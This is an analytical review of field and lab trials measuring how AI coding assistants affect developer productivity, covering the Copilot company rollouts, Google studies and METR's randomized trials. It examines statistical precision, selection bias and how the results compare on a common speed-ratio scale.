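Weighting changes the Microsoft estimate a great deal. The unweighted estimate over the whole period is 10.53% (standard error 24.82), and the weighted one is 27.38% (standard error 12.88). The two are statistically compatible, but only the weighted estimate is significant.

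If adopters gain the same amount every week, weighting only makes the estimate more precise. If the gain changes over time, the result mostly reflects the weeks with the biggest difference in adoption, which at Microsoft were around March 2023. Many of the adopters had just started then, so initial enthusiasm could have inflated the estimate. Cui and colleagues checked for changes over time and found an effect of 32.39% in the first three months after adoption and 31.51% later. There is no sign here that the effect faded, but the standard errors are around 20 points, so they could have missed a considerable change in either direction.

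### Combining the companies

The estimates for the three companies are all positive and all imprecise.

| | Increase in pull requests among adopters | Standard error | 95% interval | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.38% | 12.88 | 2% to 53% | 64% |
| Accenture | 17.94% | 18.72 | −19% to 55% | 30% |
| Third company | 54.03% | 42.63 | −30% to 138% | 6% |
| Combined | 26.08% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% | 100% |

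The combined figure is a precision-weighted average, in which each estimate counts in proportion to one divided by its squared standard error. For Microsoft this is $1/12.88^2 = 0.00603$. The corresponding values are 0.00285 for Accenture and 0.00055 for the third company, and the three add up to 0.00943. Dividing each value by this total gives the weights in the table, so the average is

$$0.639 \times 27.38 + 0.303 \times 17.94 + 0.058 \times 54.03 \approx 26.08$$

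Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{0.00943}$, or about 10.3.

The third company supplied more than 60% of the developers but has only 6% of the weight in the combined estimate, because its teams differed in access for such a short time. The figure of 4,867 developers in Cui and colleagues' abstract therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly two thirds of the weight comes from Microsoft. Combining only the other two companies gives an estimate of about 24% with a standard error of 17 points, which is close to the full estimate but no longer significant. The published abstract now adds that results "vary across experiments", but with errors this large, the differences between companies may be due to chance.

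### How much depends on the analysis?

Cui and colleagues report several other estimates of the effect on pull requests.

| Estimate | Companies | Increase in pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access effect, before the control groups got Copilot | Microsoft and Accenture | 4.66% | 3.56 |
| Adopter effect in the same weeks, unweighted | Microsoft and Accenture | 20.16% | 14.37 |
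| Adopter effect, unweighted | All three | 18.73% | 15.1 |
| Adopter effect, weighted (the main estimate) | All three | 26.08% | 10.3 |
| Adopter effect, weighted, with an abandoned trial | All three | 21.34% | 9.92 |
| Non-experimental estimate | All three | 6.24% | 1.72 |

All the experimental estimates are positive, and the effects for adopters range from about 19% to 26%. Only the weighted estimates are statistically significant. The 4.66% effect of access is compatible with no effect, though it would probably have been higher once more people were using Copilot.

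The non-experimental estimate is harder to reconcile with the main one. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting Copilot with the change among other developers over the same weeks, whatever their reason for adopting. It is precise because it includes everyone who adopted Copilot, even people in the control group who did so later. But it can be wrong if people adopt when their output is unusually high or low. For example, a developer might try a new tool during a quiet month, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

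The same method gives 52.65% at Accenture, or 22.54% if the researchers model proportional changes instead of absolute ones, so it doesn't seem very reliable there. It gives 7.63% at Microsoft and 1.70% at the third company. The two methods could give different results because people who respond to an invitation differ from other adopters, but the gap could also be due to chance. The interval around the main estimate starts just below 6%, so the randomized data don't rule out an effect as small as the non-experimental one.

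The abandoned trial was Accenture's first attempt, in April 2023. That month the company announced 19,000 layoffs, which included 42% of the developers in the trial. The layoffs affected both groups about equally, so the researchers could still compare the 204 who stayed. But Microsoft, which collected the usage data, had no data on the control group until October. Assuming nobody in that group had adopted Copilot before then, the estimated effect of Copilot is 39.18% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 36.78 percentage points.

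This trial provides very little evidence by itself, because its participants completed only about one pull request every 12 weeks. Cui and colleagues call the result conservative, since some control developers may have adopted the tool earlier than Cui and colleagues assumed. But the estimate is negative, so correcting for earlier adoption would move it further below zero. Leaving the trial out of the main average is reasonable given the missing data, but it raises the average by almost 5 points.

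*The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, an earlier preview of the project, covered 1,974 developers. It estimated that Copilot increased pull requests by 12.92% to 21.83% at Microsoft and by 7.51% to 8.69% at Accenture, depending on the specification. The final estimates for both companies are above these ranges. The preview's results were also statistically significant only with extra weight on the periods when adoption differed most.

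None of this suggests misconduct, but the analysts had a lot of freedom in choosing what to measure and how. Researchers can limit that freedom by pre-registering a trial, which means publishing the main outcome and the method before they see any results. Cui and colleagues registered their trials on 7 October 2024, ten months after the last one ended, so readers can't know whether they would have picked pull requests and the weighted method in advance. The weighting does have a good statistical justification, and the paper reports the less favourable versions. Cui and colleagues have also released replication files, so other economists can check how much the choices matter.

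Microsoft's role is another reason for caution. It owns Copilot, took part in all three companies' trials, and employs two of the six authors. An independent trial of the same kind would be more useful than another reanalysis.

### Commits, builds and code quality

The researchers also had data on commits and builds from Microsoft and Accenture. Among adopters, commits rose by 13.55% (standard error 10.0) and builds by 38.38% (12.55). If Copilot simply helped people do more of the same work, all three counts should rise by similar percentages. The standard errors are large enough to be consistent with that, but the increase in builds could also mean that developers accepted a suggestion, ran a build to see whether it worked, and tried again.

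Accenture's results fit this explanation. The number of builds there rose by 92.40% (26.78), while the share that succeeded fell by 17.40% (7.12), from about 51% to 42%. At Microsoft, the number of builds rose by 23.19% (14.20) and the success rate barely changed. More failed builds aren't necessarily bad, since running a build is an easy way to find mistakes, but counting them is a poor way to measure finished work.

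The number of successful builds can rise while the success rate falls. If a developer goes from 10 builds with 5 successes to 20 builds with 9 successes, successful builds rise by 80%, but the success rate falls from 50% to 45%. GitHub's *Research* (2024) describes a randomized trial at Accenture and treats an 84% increase in successful builds as a sign of better code. It also reports 8.69% more pull requests, which matches the highest Accenture figure in the preview, and a 15% increase in their merge rate.

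Only Microsoft supplied data on code review. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by 9.88% among adopters, with a standard error of 3.28. Cui and colleagues found no significant change in the number of comments, in conflicts with other people's changes, or in the time until the code was merged. The estimated 22.65% rise in comments could easily be chance, since its standard error was 28.07.

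These measures are some evidence that Copilot users weren't sending their colleagues a lot of bad code. They don't show how often the code later failed, and Demirer told Walsh that the researchers never had access to the code. The averages also leave out weeks in which a developer had no pull request. If Copilot led people to submit small, easy changes in weeks when they would otherwise have submitted nothing, the approval rate could rise without any improvement in the rest of their work.

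### Did less experienced developers gain more?

At Microsoft, developers seemed to gain more if they were newer to the company, held more junior jobs or had lower past output.

| Microsoft developers | Increase in pull requests | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter or longer time at the company | 39% or 13% | 0.21 |
| Junior or senior level | 40% or 7% | 0.13 |
| Lower or higher past output | 33% or 24% | 0.65 |

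None of these differences is statistically significant. If short- and long-tenure developers gained equally from Copilot, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. Commits and builds show the same pattern, but they come from the same people in the same weeks, so the three measures together are weaker evidence than three separate studies would be.

The pattern weakens when developers are split into quarters by past output. Cui and colleagues found that pull requests rose by 15% in the least productive quarter, 53% in the next, 31% in the third and 18% in the most productive. If the tool helped weaker developers most, the bottom quarter should have gained more, though estimates for such small groups are very noisy.

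The evidence on adoption is stronger. By the end of the sample period, 81.6% of short-tenure developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of those who had been at Microsoft longer than the median (somewhere between two and four years). Short-tenure developers were also more likely to keep using it. Because anyone who has tried the tool counts as an adopter, long-tenure developers who quit early lower their group's estimated gain. Part of the gap in estimated gains may therefore reflect how much each group used Copilot rather than how much it helped them.

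The abstract's unqualified claim that less experienced developers had greater productivity gains is too strong for p-values like these. Demirer likewise told Walsh that the researchers don't see much of an effect for experienced developers, but the estimates for long-tenure developers are between 8% and 13% across the three measures of output. An effect too small for this trial to detect is at least as plausible as no effect.

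### Other workplace trials of code completion

Few other companies have published anything similar, and some studies cited as field experiments weren't randomized. For example, *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied CodeFuse, an assistant that the Chinese technology company Ant Group introduced in September 2023. It compared 335 programmers in two departments that got the tool with 884 programmers elsewhere in the company, after matching them on experience and past output. The programmers with CodeFuse produced 55% more lines of code. The increase was 67% for those with at most a year of experience, but was not significant for the rest, who asked the tool for help much less often.

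Matching can't account for events that affect a whole department, such as a deadline or a new project, and only two departments had the tool. In a keynote speech, Gambacorta called the study a quasi-experiment, which is the more accurate term. Lines of code are also an awkward measure here because the tool itself writes code. The AI's own text accounted for 11 to 18 of the 55 points, and Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time saved.

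Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, randomized individual developers. They recruited engineers at a large software company and, among those who had never used Copilot, gave some access to it for three weeks. Participants filled in a daily diary, and the researchers collected data on their coding during the trial and the six weeks before it. After excluding people who dropped out or didn't follow their assignment, they had 35 developers with Copilot and 29 without. Exclusions like these can undo randomization. For example, the researchers had balanced the groups by gender, but one final group had ten women and the other had three.

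Copilot users came to see such tools as more useful and enjoyable, though they didn't trust the generated code any more than before. The trial was too small to measure an effect of plausible size on output. If these developers' pull requests varied as much as those in Microsoft's larger trial, the 95% interval would extend roughly 50 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Butler and colleagues were mainly interested in beliefs, for which a small sample is less of a problem.

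Google has enough developers to detect much smaller effects. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) compared more than 10,000 developers who had an early completion tool with a control group over three months. The time between one build or test and the next fell by 6%, reported at the 90% confidence level. Tabachnyk and Nikolov don't say that Google assigned the groups at random, and a shorter gap between builds doesn't necessarily mean more finished work.

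A later trial at Google was clearly randomized. Johnston and Tang (2024), in *Safely repairing broken builds with ML*, gave half of all Google developers an AI feature that suggests fixes when a build fails, a much narrower job than completing code. Over 11 weeks, developers with access submitted about 2% more code changes a week than the rest and spent about 2% less coding time on each. These are effects of having access to the feature, so the comparable figure from Microsoft and Accenture is the 4.66% rather than the 26%. The trial shows that a large enough company can measure an effect of 2%, which the three Copilot trials were far too small to do.

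Google's published trials of code completion itself since then have mostly been short. In one, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (*Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, 2026) randomly gave some developers a version that drew on more of the surrounding code. Each group had over 2,500 people, and after two weeks the share of code written by AI was 11% higher in the group with that version. The trial compared two versions of the tool, so it doesn't show how much developers gain from having completion at all. Measuring that would require keeping the tool from a group of developers for a long time, which the researchers describe as costly.

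They therefore used non-experimental data to study Transform Code, a feature that edits code in response to a written instruction. Developers who started using it in 2024 submitted 17.5% more code changes a month than non-adopters, after adjustment for earlier differences, with an interval from 15.9% to 19.0%. The interval is narrow because the sample included about 54,000 people, but it doesn't account for bias. Active coding time per change, adjusted for the size of the change, didn't change significantly. If each change took as long as before, the adopters must have spent more time coding, perhaps because they discovered the feature when they had a lot of code to write. The increase was largest in the first two months, which is consistent with both that explanation and the novelty effect that Tabachnyk and colleagues suggest.

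## What happened when experienced developers worked on their own projects?

METR's trials studied real work, as the company rollouts did, and measured how long tasks took, as the lab studies did. Developers chose tasks from projects they knew well, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second trial, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI saved time, but METR considers the data from that trial unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

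### How the first trial worked

METR recruited contributors to open-source projects. Becker and colleagues narrowed 51 interested developers down to about 20, and the final data cover 16. These 16 had, on average, worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The typical project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed issues they wanted to work on anyway, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each issue. If it was, developers could use any tool or none. Otherwise they had to avoid all generative AI, including code completion. One issue was that a function for splitting text into sentences treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour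 without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip ruled out AI, and the fix took 24 minutes.

Developers reported their own active working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour with no bonus for speed, because a bonus might have led them to split issues or lower their standards. They had less reason to hurry than the freelancers in the web-server trial, but this was equally true whether or not they were allowed to use AI.

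Tasks varied a lot in length, so the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,AI_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $AI_i$ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Developers made the forecasts before the coin flip, so adjusting for them can't introduce bias. The percentage change in time, $e^{\beta} - 1$, was 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

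The raw averages show a slowdown of 34%, larger than the 19% estimate. Most of the difference arises because the 136 tasks with AI allowed were, by chance, harder than the 110 without it. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other tasks. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for this gives about 1.22, or a 22% slowdown.

The published interval mainly reflects chance differences between tasks. Becker and colleagues also tried repeatedly redrawing both the developers and their tasks, which gave a somewhat wider interval. The published interval starts at 2%, so it wouldn't have to widen much to include zero. The trial is decent evidence of a slowdown among these developers and stronger evidence against the large time savings that nearly everyone expected.

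### Why did developers think AI had saved them time?

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecast works out to 76 minutes and the later estimate to 80, but the measured effect implies 119. Outside experts who had received a detailed description of the trial were further off. On average, 34 economists forecast a 39% reduction and 54 machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

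The developers were wrong about AI's average effect, but they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the largest time savings.

The developers would have struggled to learn the average effect from experience, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The confidence interval for the whole trial implies a standard error of about 8%. For one developer with 15 tasks, the standard error would be about four times as large, or 32%, which is too large to distinguish a 20% saving from a 19% slowdown. Their estimate of a 20% saving also comes from a single question in an exit survey, so it reflects a general impression.

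The developers may have thought AI sped them up partly because it made the work feel easier. Domenic Denicola, who maintains the jsdom project and took part in the trial, wrote that AI slowed him down but felt helpful. He had estimated that one task, writing a large batch of tests, would take an hour, but with AI it took 4 hours and 20 minutes. Getting the agent to do all the work became a kind of game, which he found more fun than writing similar tests by hand. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Nate Rush, one of the paper's lead authors, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study doesn't fully explain why the developers' beliefs differed from the measured results.

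People don't always overestimate how much AI helps, though. Participants in the web-server trial guessed too low, so we can't correct every survey by subtracting the 40 points or so by which METR's developers were wrong. Self-reports alone can't establish even whether AI saves time, and METR still treats them cautiously. When Anthropic's staff estimated in late 2026 that AI let them work up to 12 times as fast, METR called this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

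### What slowed the developers down?

METR's staff and contractors labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, of which 84 hours were reliable enough to analyse. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many separately, so the five are plausible explanations rather than established causes.

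- **Overoptimism.** Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down. Their belief that it was helping probably explains why they carried on, but it doesn't explain why AI was slow in the first place.
- **Familiarity with the code.** The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind the developers knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code is committed) thought AI saved him three hours. The ratings behind this comparison cover only the second half of the trial.
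- **Large, complex projects.** Developers reported that AI made unrelated edits elsewhere in the code, which they then had to find and undo. The evidence here is mostly their own accounts.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** A maintainer may know that an odd-looking line keeps old data working, but the model doesn't. Developers said AI behaved like a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

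In the labelled recordings with AI allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. If a task took 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, that would be about 15 minutes, or most of the 19-minute slowdown. But AI also saved some coding time, so prompting and idle time must have added to the total. The recordings overrepresent short tasks because METR labelled those first.

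The projects' strict standards probably made the unreliable output take longer to fix. In early tests on several of the same projects, agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Developers wouldn't need to fix these problems in a throwaway script.

For another ten possible causes, the evidence was mixed or missing.

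| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overusing AI because of the experiment | Some developers reported this, but there was no clear difference in their slowdown |
| Unusual tasks | They were ordinary issues, but smaller than average |
| Doing more on each task with AI | 47% more code per forecast hour (p = 0.16), but developers who noticed their tasks growing had less slowdown |
| Order of tasks | Developers chose the order after the coin flip, though none reported favouring one condition |
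| Recruitment | Heavy AI users may have stayed away |
| Trading speed for ease | Some developers found working with AI less effort, others noticed no difference |
| Worse first drafts | 15 minutes of work after review with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be chance |
| Lack of skill with AI tools | No clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor |
| Slow responses | Waiting took 4% of the time, and only a minority complained |
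| Not getting the most out of the models | Cursor generated little text per request, and running many attempts might have worked better |

The remaining six explanations had little support. Developers mostly used leading models of the time, and they used AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. Different statistical methods gave similar results. For the same tasks, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. Developers accidentally left only 7 tasks unfinished without AI and 6 with it, and those who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI.

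The sixth was an unfamiliar editor. vale.rocks' *Micros* (2025) points out that Cursor differed from some developers' usual tools, which could have slowed them down for reasons unrelated to AI. But developers who used comparable editors in both conditions still took 24% longer on tasks with AI.

### Objections to the first trial

The trial randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without AI, and each developer worked both ways. This makes the most common objection, that 16 developers are too few, less serious, but the small number still limits how far the results apply to other developers. An estimated three quarters of the 16 took longer with AI, so some developers may benefit even in this setting.

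Critics also argue that the developers hadn't practised enough. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result. A short learning period is therefore unlikely to explain the slowdown.

There is much less evidence about developers with more Cursor experience. The only developer recorded as having more than 50 hours with Cursor took roughly 25% less time with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he'd had over 100 hours before the trial, and including his tasks brings the estimated time saving for that group to about zero. Denicola doubts that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, since he found agent mode easy to learn. But he thought that someone who used agents every day might benefit from customizing them,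 which he hadn't considered worthwhile for nine tasks.

The third objection is that the projects were unusual, and Becker and colleagues largely agree. They say their results are compatible with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This limits where the finding applies but gives no reason to doubt the measurement. The trial also provides little evidence about newer ways of working. Denicola expected the biggest gains to come from running many agents in parallel, but he and the others did one task at a time.

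### The second trial

METR began another round of the experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories, and the new recruits' projects included smaller and newer ones. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become much more common by then. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

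| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | 19% longer | 18% less | 4% less |
| 95% interval | 2% to 39% longer | 38% less to 9% longer | 15% less to 9% longer |

METR describes the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread because the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* says the returning developers' estimate was essentially unchanged, but its direction reversed. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns about the opposite mistake, after seeing posts that presented the 18% as a proven productivity gain.

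Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) analysed all the tasks together and estimated that AI reduced time by 6%. A precision-weighted average of METR's two estimates is also a 6% reduction, with an interval from about 16% less time to 5% more.

The change since the first trial is harder to attribute to chance. The time taken with AI fell from 1.19 to 0.82 times the time taken without it, a 31% drop in the ratio. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that drop runs from roughly 5% to 50%. The comparison is rough because six of the original developers didn't return and the tasks, tools and pay had all changed.

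### How selection affects the second estimate

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The problems come from choices developers made both before and after tasks were randomly assigned. If developers avoid the trial or hold back tasks before assignment, the comparison is still fair but covers less typical people and tasks. Abandoning tasks after assignment may bias the comparison itself.

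The first problem was recruitment. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, so the trial missed many of the people who expected the most help from AI. Suppose a third of developers refuse, and AI would save them 40% of their time but save the others only 5%. The trial would then measure a 5% saving, although the average for all developers is about 17%. Microsoft's comparison ended early for a similar reason.

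The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder, since developers had less reason to accept working without AI. If it mainly drove away AI enthusiasts, it also made the estimated time saving too small. It may have changed the sample in other ways too, such as by deterring developers with well-paid alternatives, and this could have raised or lowered the estimate.

In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did join said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only 2 with AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

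Suppose a developer has ten 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% of the time, plus one task that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer submits every task, AI cuts the total from 40 hours to 21. If the developer leaves out the long task, the measured saving is 5%.

This assumes that AI saves more time on the tasks where developers expect it to. The first trial leaves room for doubt, because developers' average forecast was badly wrong, but their forecasts still gave some indication of which tasks suited AI. TFD found a similar pattern in the second trial, where AI saved 12% of the time on tasks for which developers had predicted a particularly large benefit, compared with 6% overall. So METR is probably right that withheld tasks make the estimated time saving too small.

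The estimate could still overstate the gain in value. Without AI, the developer in the example might never have done the 20-hour task, because it wasn't worth 20 hours. Saving 18 hours on it is then worth much less than 18 hours of the developer's usual work. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes cases in which the gain on tasks people take up because of AI greatly exceeds the gain in value.

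After tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks that forbade it, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the recorded no-AI times are too short and AI's time savings look too small. If they skipped tasks for unrelated reasons, the bias could be small or go the other way. METR doesn't report how long the missing tasks would have taken.

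Task times also became hard to measure once developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, does unrelated work for an hour, then spends 15 minutes checking the result. If the developer records all 85 minutes, the task appears to take 42% longer with AI. If they record only the 25 active minutes, it appears to take 58% less time. The second figure is closer to the time the developer spent on the task, but it may leave out interruptions and the effort of switching between tasks. METR considers these times unreliable, and the direction of the error depends on what each developer chose to record.

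Some developers also said that their finished work differed with and without AI, such as in code quality or the number of tests they wrote. Writing more tests with AI would make the time saving look too small, while checking the work less carefully would make it look too large.

The selection problems that METR considers most serious probably make the time saving look too small. METR also says these problems affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, whose results would be especially useful and can't be reliably estimated from the developers who stayed.

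### Other ways to run the trial

One of several alternatives METR has proposed is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. More people might agree to give up AI for a few days than for months, and researchers could check that they finish every task. But a few days may not include the slow or badly defined parts of a project, and people might behave differently during an unusual, closely watched week.

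Higher pay would also be expensive. Paying for 800 two-hour tasks would cost $240,000 at the original rate of $150 an hour and $80,000 at the reduced rate. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because researchers have to pay for the extra hours people need without it, as METR (2026) notes in its survey of technical workers. A task that takes 20 hours without AI would cost $3,000 at the original rate, even if AI could reduce it to two hours.

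METR could also randomize by developer instead of by task, so that each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Developers would then have no reason to withhold individual tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. They should still list their tasks before learning their group, because those without AI might otherwise choose easier ones.

More developers would probably refuse, though, because they would risk losing AI for all of their work instead of half. Comparing different people would also add noise. If developers' average times had a standard deviation of about 50%, splitting 57 developers into two groups would give a standard error of about 13%, even with many tasks per person. The combined estimate from METR's second trial has an error of about 6%.

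Assigning fixed tasks would prevent developers from choosing tasks that suit AI, but it would make the experiment a lab study again. Developers would lose most of the advantage of knowing the code, which the first trial suggests is one reason AI helped them so little. The result might be more precise, but it would no longer show what happens when experts work on their own projects. Developers assigned to work without AI could still quit.

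METR also plans to study data from ordinary software work, run more careful surveys and test agents working alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they can't replace the trial because they provide no randomized comparison with people working without it.

METR's Spanish-language publications list, *Investigación*, shows no further developer trial between February and August 2026. In November, METR's *Notas de investigación* described a pilot of a fixed-task design. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model.

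Everyone in the pilot has an AI model, so nobody has to agree to work without one. Because the hours are fixed, researchers also don't have to decide how long a task took when an agent did part of it. But the pilot compares a newer model with an older one, so even a precise result wouldn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. To measure that, researchers would still need a group willing to work without AI, or an earlier estimate for the older model on similar tasks.

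## How far apart are the results on a common scale?

The web-server trial measured a 55.8% cut in time and the rollouts measured a 26% rise in output, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. As speed ratios (time without AI divided by time with it), they become 2.26 and 1.26. This means the freelancers with Copilot did 126% more work per hour, while the developers who adopted it at work completed 26% more pull requests per week.

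Some researchers have compared cuts in time with increases in output without converting them to the same unit. Cui and colleagues call their 26% increase in output substantially smaller than the 58% cut in time they attribute to the web-server trial (the published figure is 55.8%). Paradis and colleagues compare Google's 21% cut in time with both the trial's 56% and the rollouts' 26%, and say it fits the rollouts better. Their conclusion holds after conversion, because taking 21% less time is equivalent to producing 27% more per hour.

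### The results as speed ratios

METR's developers took 1.19 times as long with AI in early 2025, for example, which gives a ratio of 1/1.19 = 0.84. For the rollouts, the ratio is the number of pull requests with Copilot divided by the number without it. The researchers did not report the ratios and intervals below, which are calculated from the published figures.

| Result | Published effect | Speed ratio | 95% interval | Tools |
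|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-server trial | 55.8% less time | 2.26 | 1.27 to about 9 | Copilot, May–June 2022 |
| Google | 21% less time | 1.27 | 0.97 to 1.67 | Internal features, summer 2024 |
| Rollouts, adopters | 26% more pull requests a week | 1.26 | 1.06 to 1.46 | Copilot, 2022–2023 |
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more time | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February–June 2025 |
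| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% less time | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 | Newer tools, including coding agents, from August 2025 |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 4% less time | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 | Same |

The 9 in the top row comes from the 89% saving at the upper end of the published interval and isn't a realistic possibility. When the saving is near 100%, a small change in it changes the ratio a lot, so a saving of 94% would give almost 17. Even the central estimate of 2.26 drops to 2.0 or less without the four very slow finishers in the control group.

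The conversion makes the gap between the web-server trial and the rollouts look much larger. But the lower end of the web-server interval, 1.27, is almost the same as the rollouts' central estimate. In a rough test that treats both results as cuts in time, a gap this large would have about a 6% chance of arising if the two true effects were equal. The published numbers are therefore compatible with a very large difference and, barely, with no difference.

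METR's early-2025 result is harder to reconcile with the rollouts than the web-server trial's is. The rollouts' ratio is 1.5 times METR's, which is a smaller gap than the factor of 1.8 between the web-server trial and the rollouts, but these two estimates are more precise. The difference is about 3.6 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. The evidence for a real difference would be somewhat weaker using the wider interval that Becker and colleagues got by resampling developers as well as tasks.

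### Do the three companies differ from one another?

The estimates for adopters convert to ratios of 1.27 at Microsoft, 1.18 at Accenture and 1.54 at the third company. Cui and colleagues write that their estimates "vary significantly" and suggest that Accenture's developers may use more niche programming languages, which Copilot handles less well. They also suggest that Microsoft's adopters may have been people who expected to benefit, since the company only sent emails about Copilot, while some of Accenture's may have signed up to please their managers.

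These explanations are plausible, but there may be nothing to explain. The usual test measures how far each company's estimate, $\hat\beta_e$, lies from the combined estimate, $\hat\beta$, in units of its own standard error:

$$Q = \sum_e \left(\frac{\hat\beta_e - \hat\beta}{SE_e}\right)^2$$

For pull requests, Microsoft contributes 0.01 to $Q$, Accenture 0.19 and the third company 0.43, for a total of 0.63. With three companies, the test has two degrees of freedom, so if Copilot had the same true effect everywhere, $Q$ would average 2 and would be 0.63 or more about 73% of the time. Adding Accenture's abandoned trial, with its estimate of 39% fewer pull requests, raises $Q$ only to about 3.5 on three degrees of freedom (p = 0.31).

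Microsoft's and Accenture's estimates differ by 9 percentage points, but they are so noisy that the gap would have to be about 45 points for a direct comparison to be significant. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the effects were equal.

The evidence of a difference is stronger for builds, which rose by 92% among adopters at Accenture and 23% at Microsoft. The gap is about 2.3 times its standard error (p = 0.02). But both companies supplied data on four outcomes, and comparing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. Builds also partly reflect trial and error, so the gap is weak evidence that Copilot helped Accenture's developers more.

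### What the conversion assumes

The rollout ratio requires stronger assumptions than the others, because the companies counted pull requests and didn't time them. Let $c$ be the ratio of pull requests with and without Copilot, $h$ the ratio of hours spent on this work, and $k$ the ratio of the amount of work in an average pull request. Then

$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{c \times k}{h}$$

The table uses $h = k = 1$. If adopters spent 10% more hours coding and their pull requests were 10% smaller, the speed ratio would be 1.26 × 0.9 / 1.1 = 1.03, nearly eliminating the gain. If pull requests stayed the same size and adopters coded for 10% fewer hours, the ratio would be 1.40. Cui and colleagues report no data on hours, so it's hard to say whether 1.26 is too high or too low.

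Other estimates based on output have the same problem. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses this figure to estimate the output of the company's researchers, but has to assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as before.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. They concluded that a statistical meta-analysis wasn't feasible, and that even results about time can usually be compared only by direction. I think the six results in the table can be compared more closely than that, because they all come from recorded times or counts rather than opinions. But the ratios describe different things,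 such as a single assignment in the web-server trial and a whole week's output in the rollouts.

### Access instead of adoption

The conversion also assumes that adopters are representative of developers in general. We can avoid this assumption by using the access effect. At Microsoft and Accenture it was 4.66%, which gives a ratio of 1.05, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.12.

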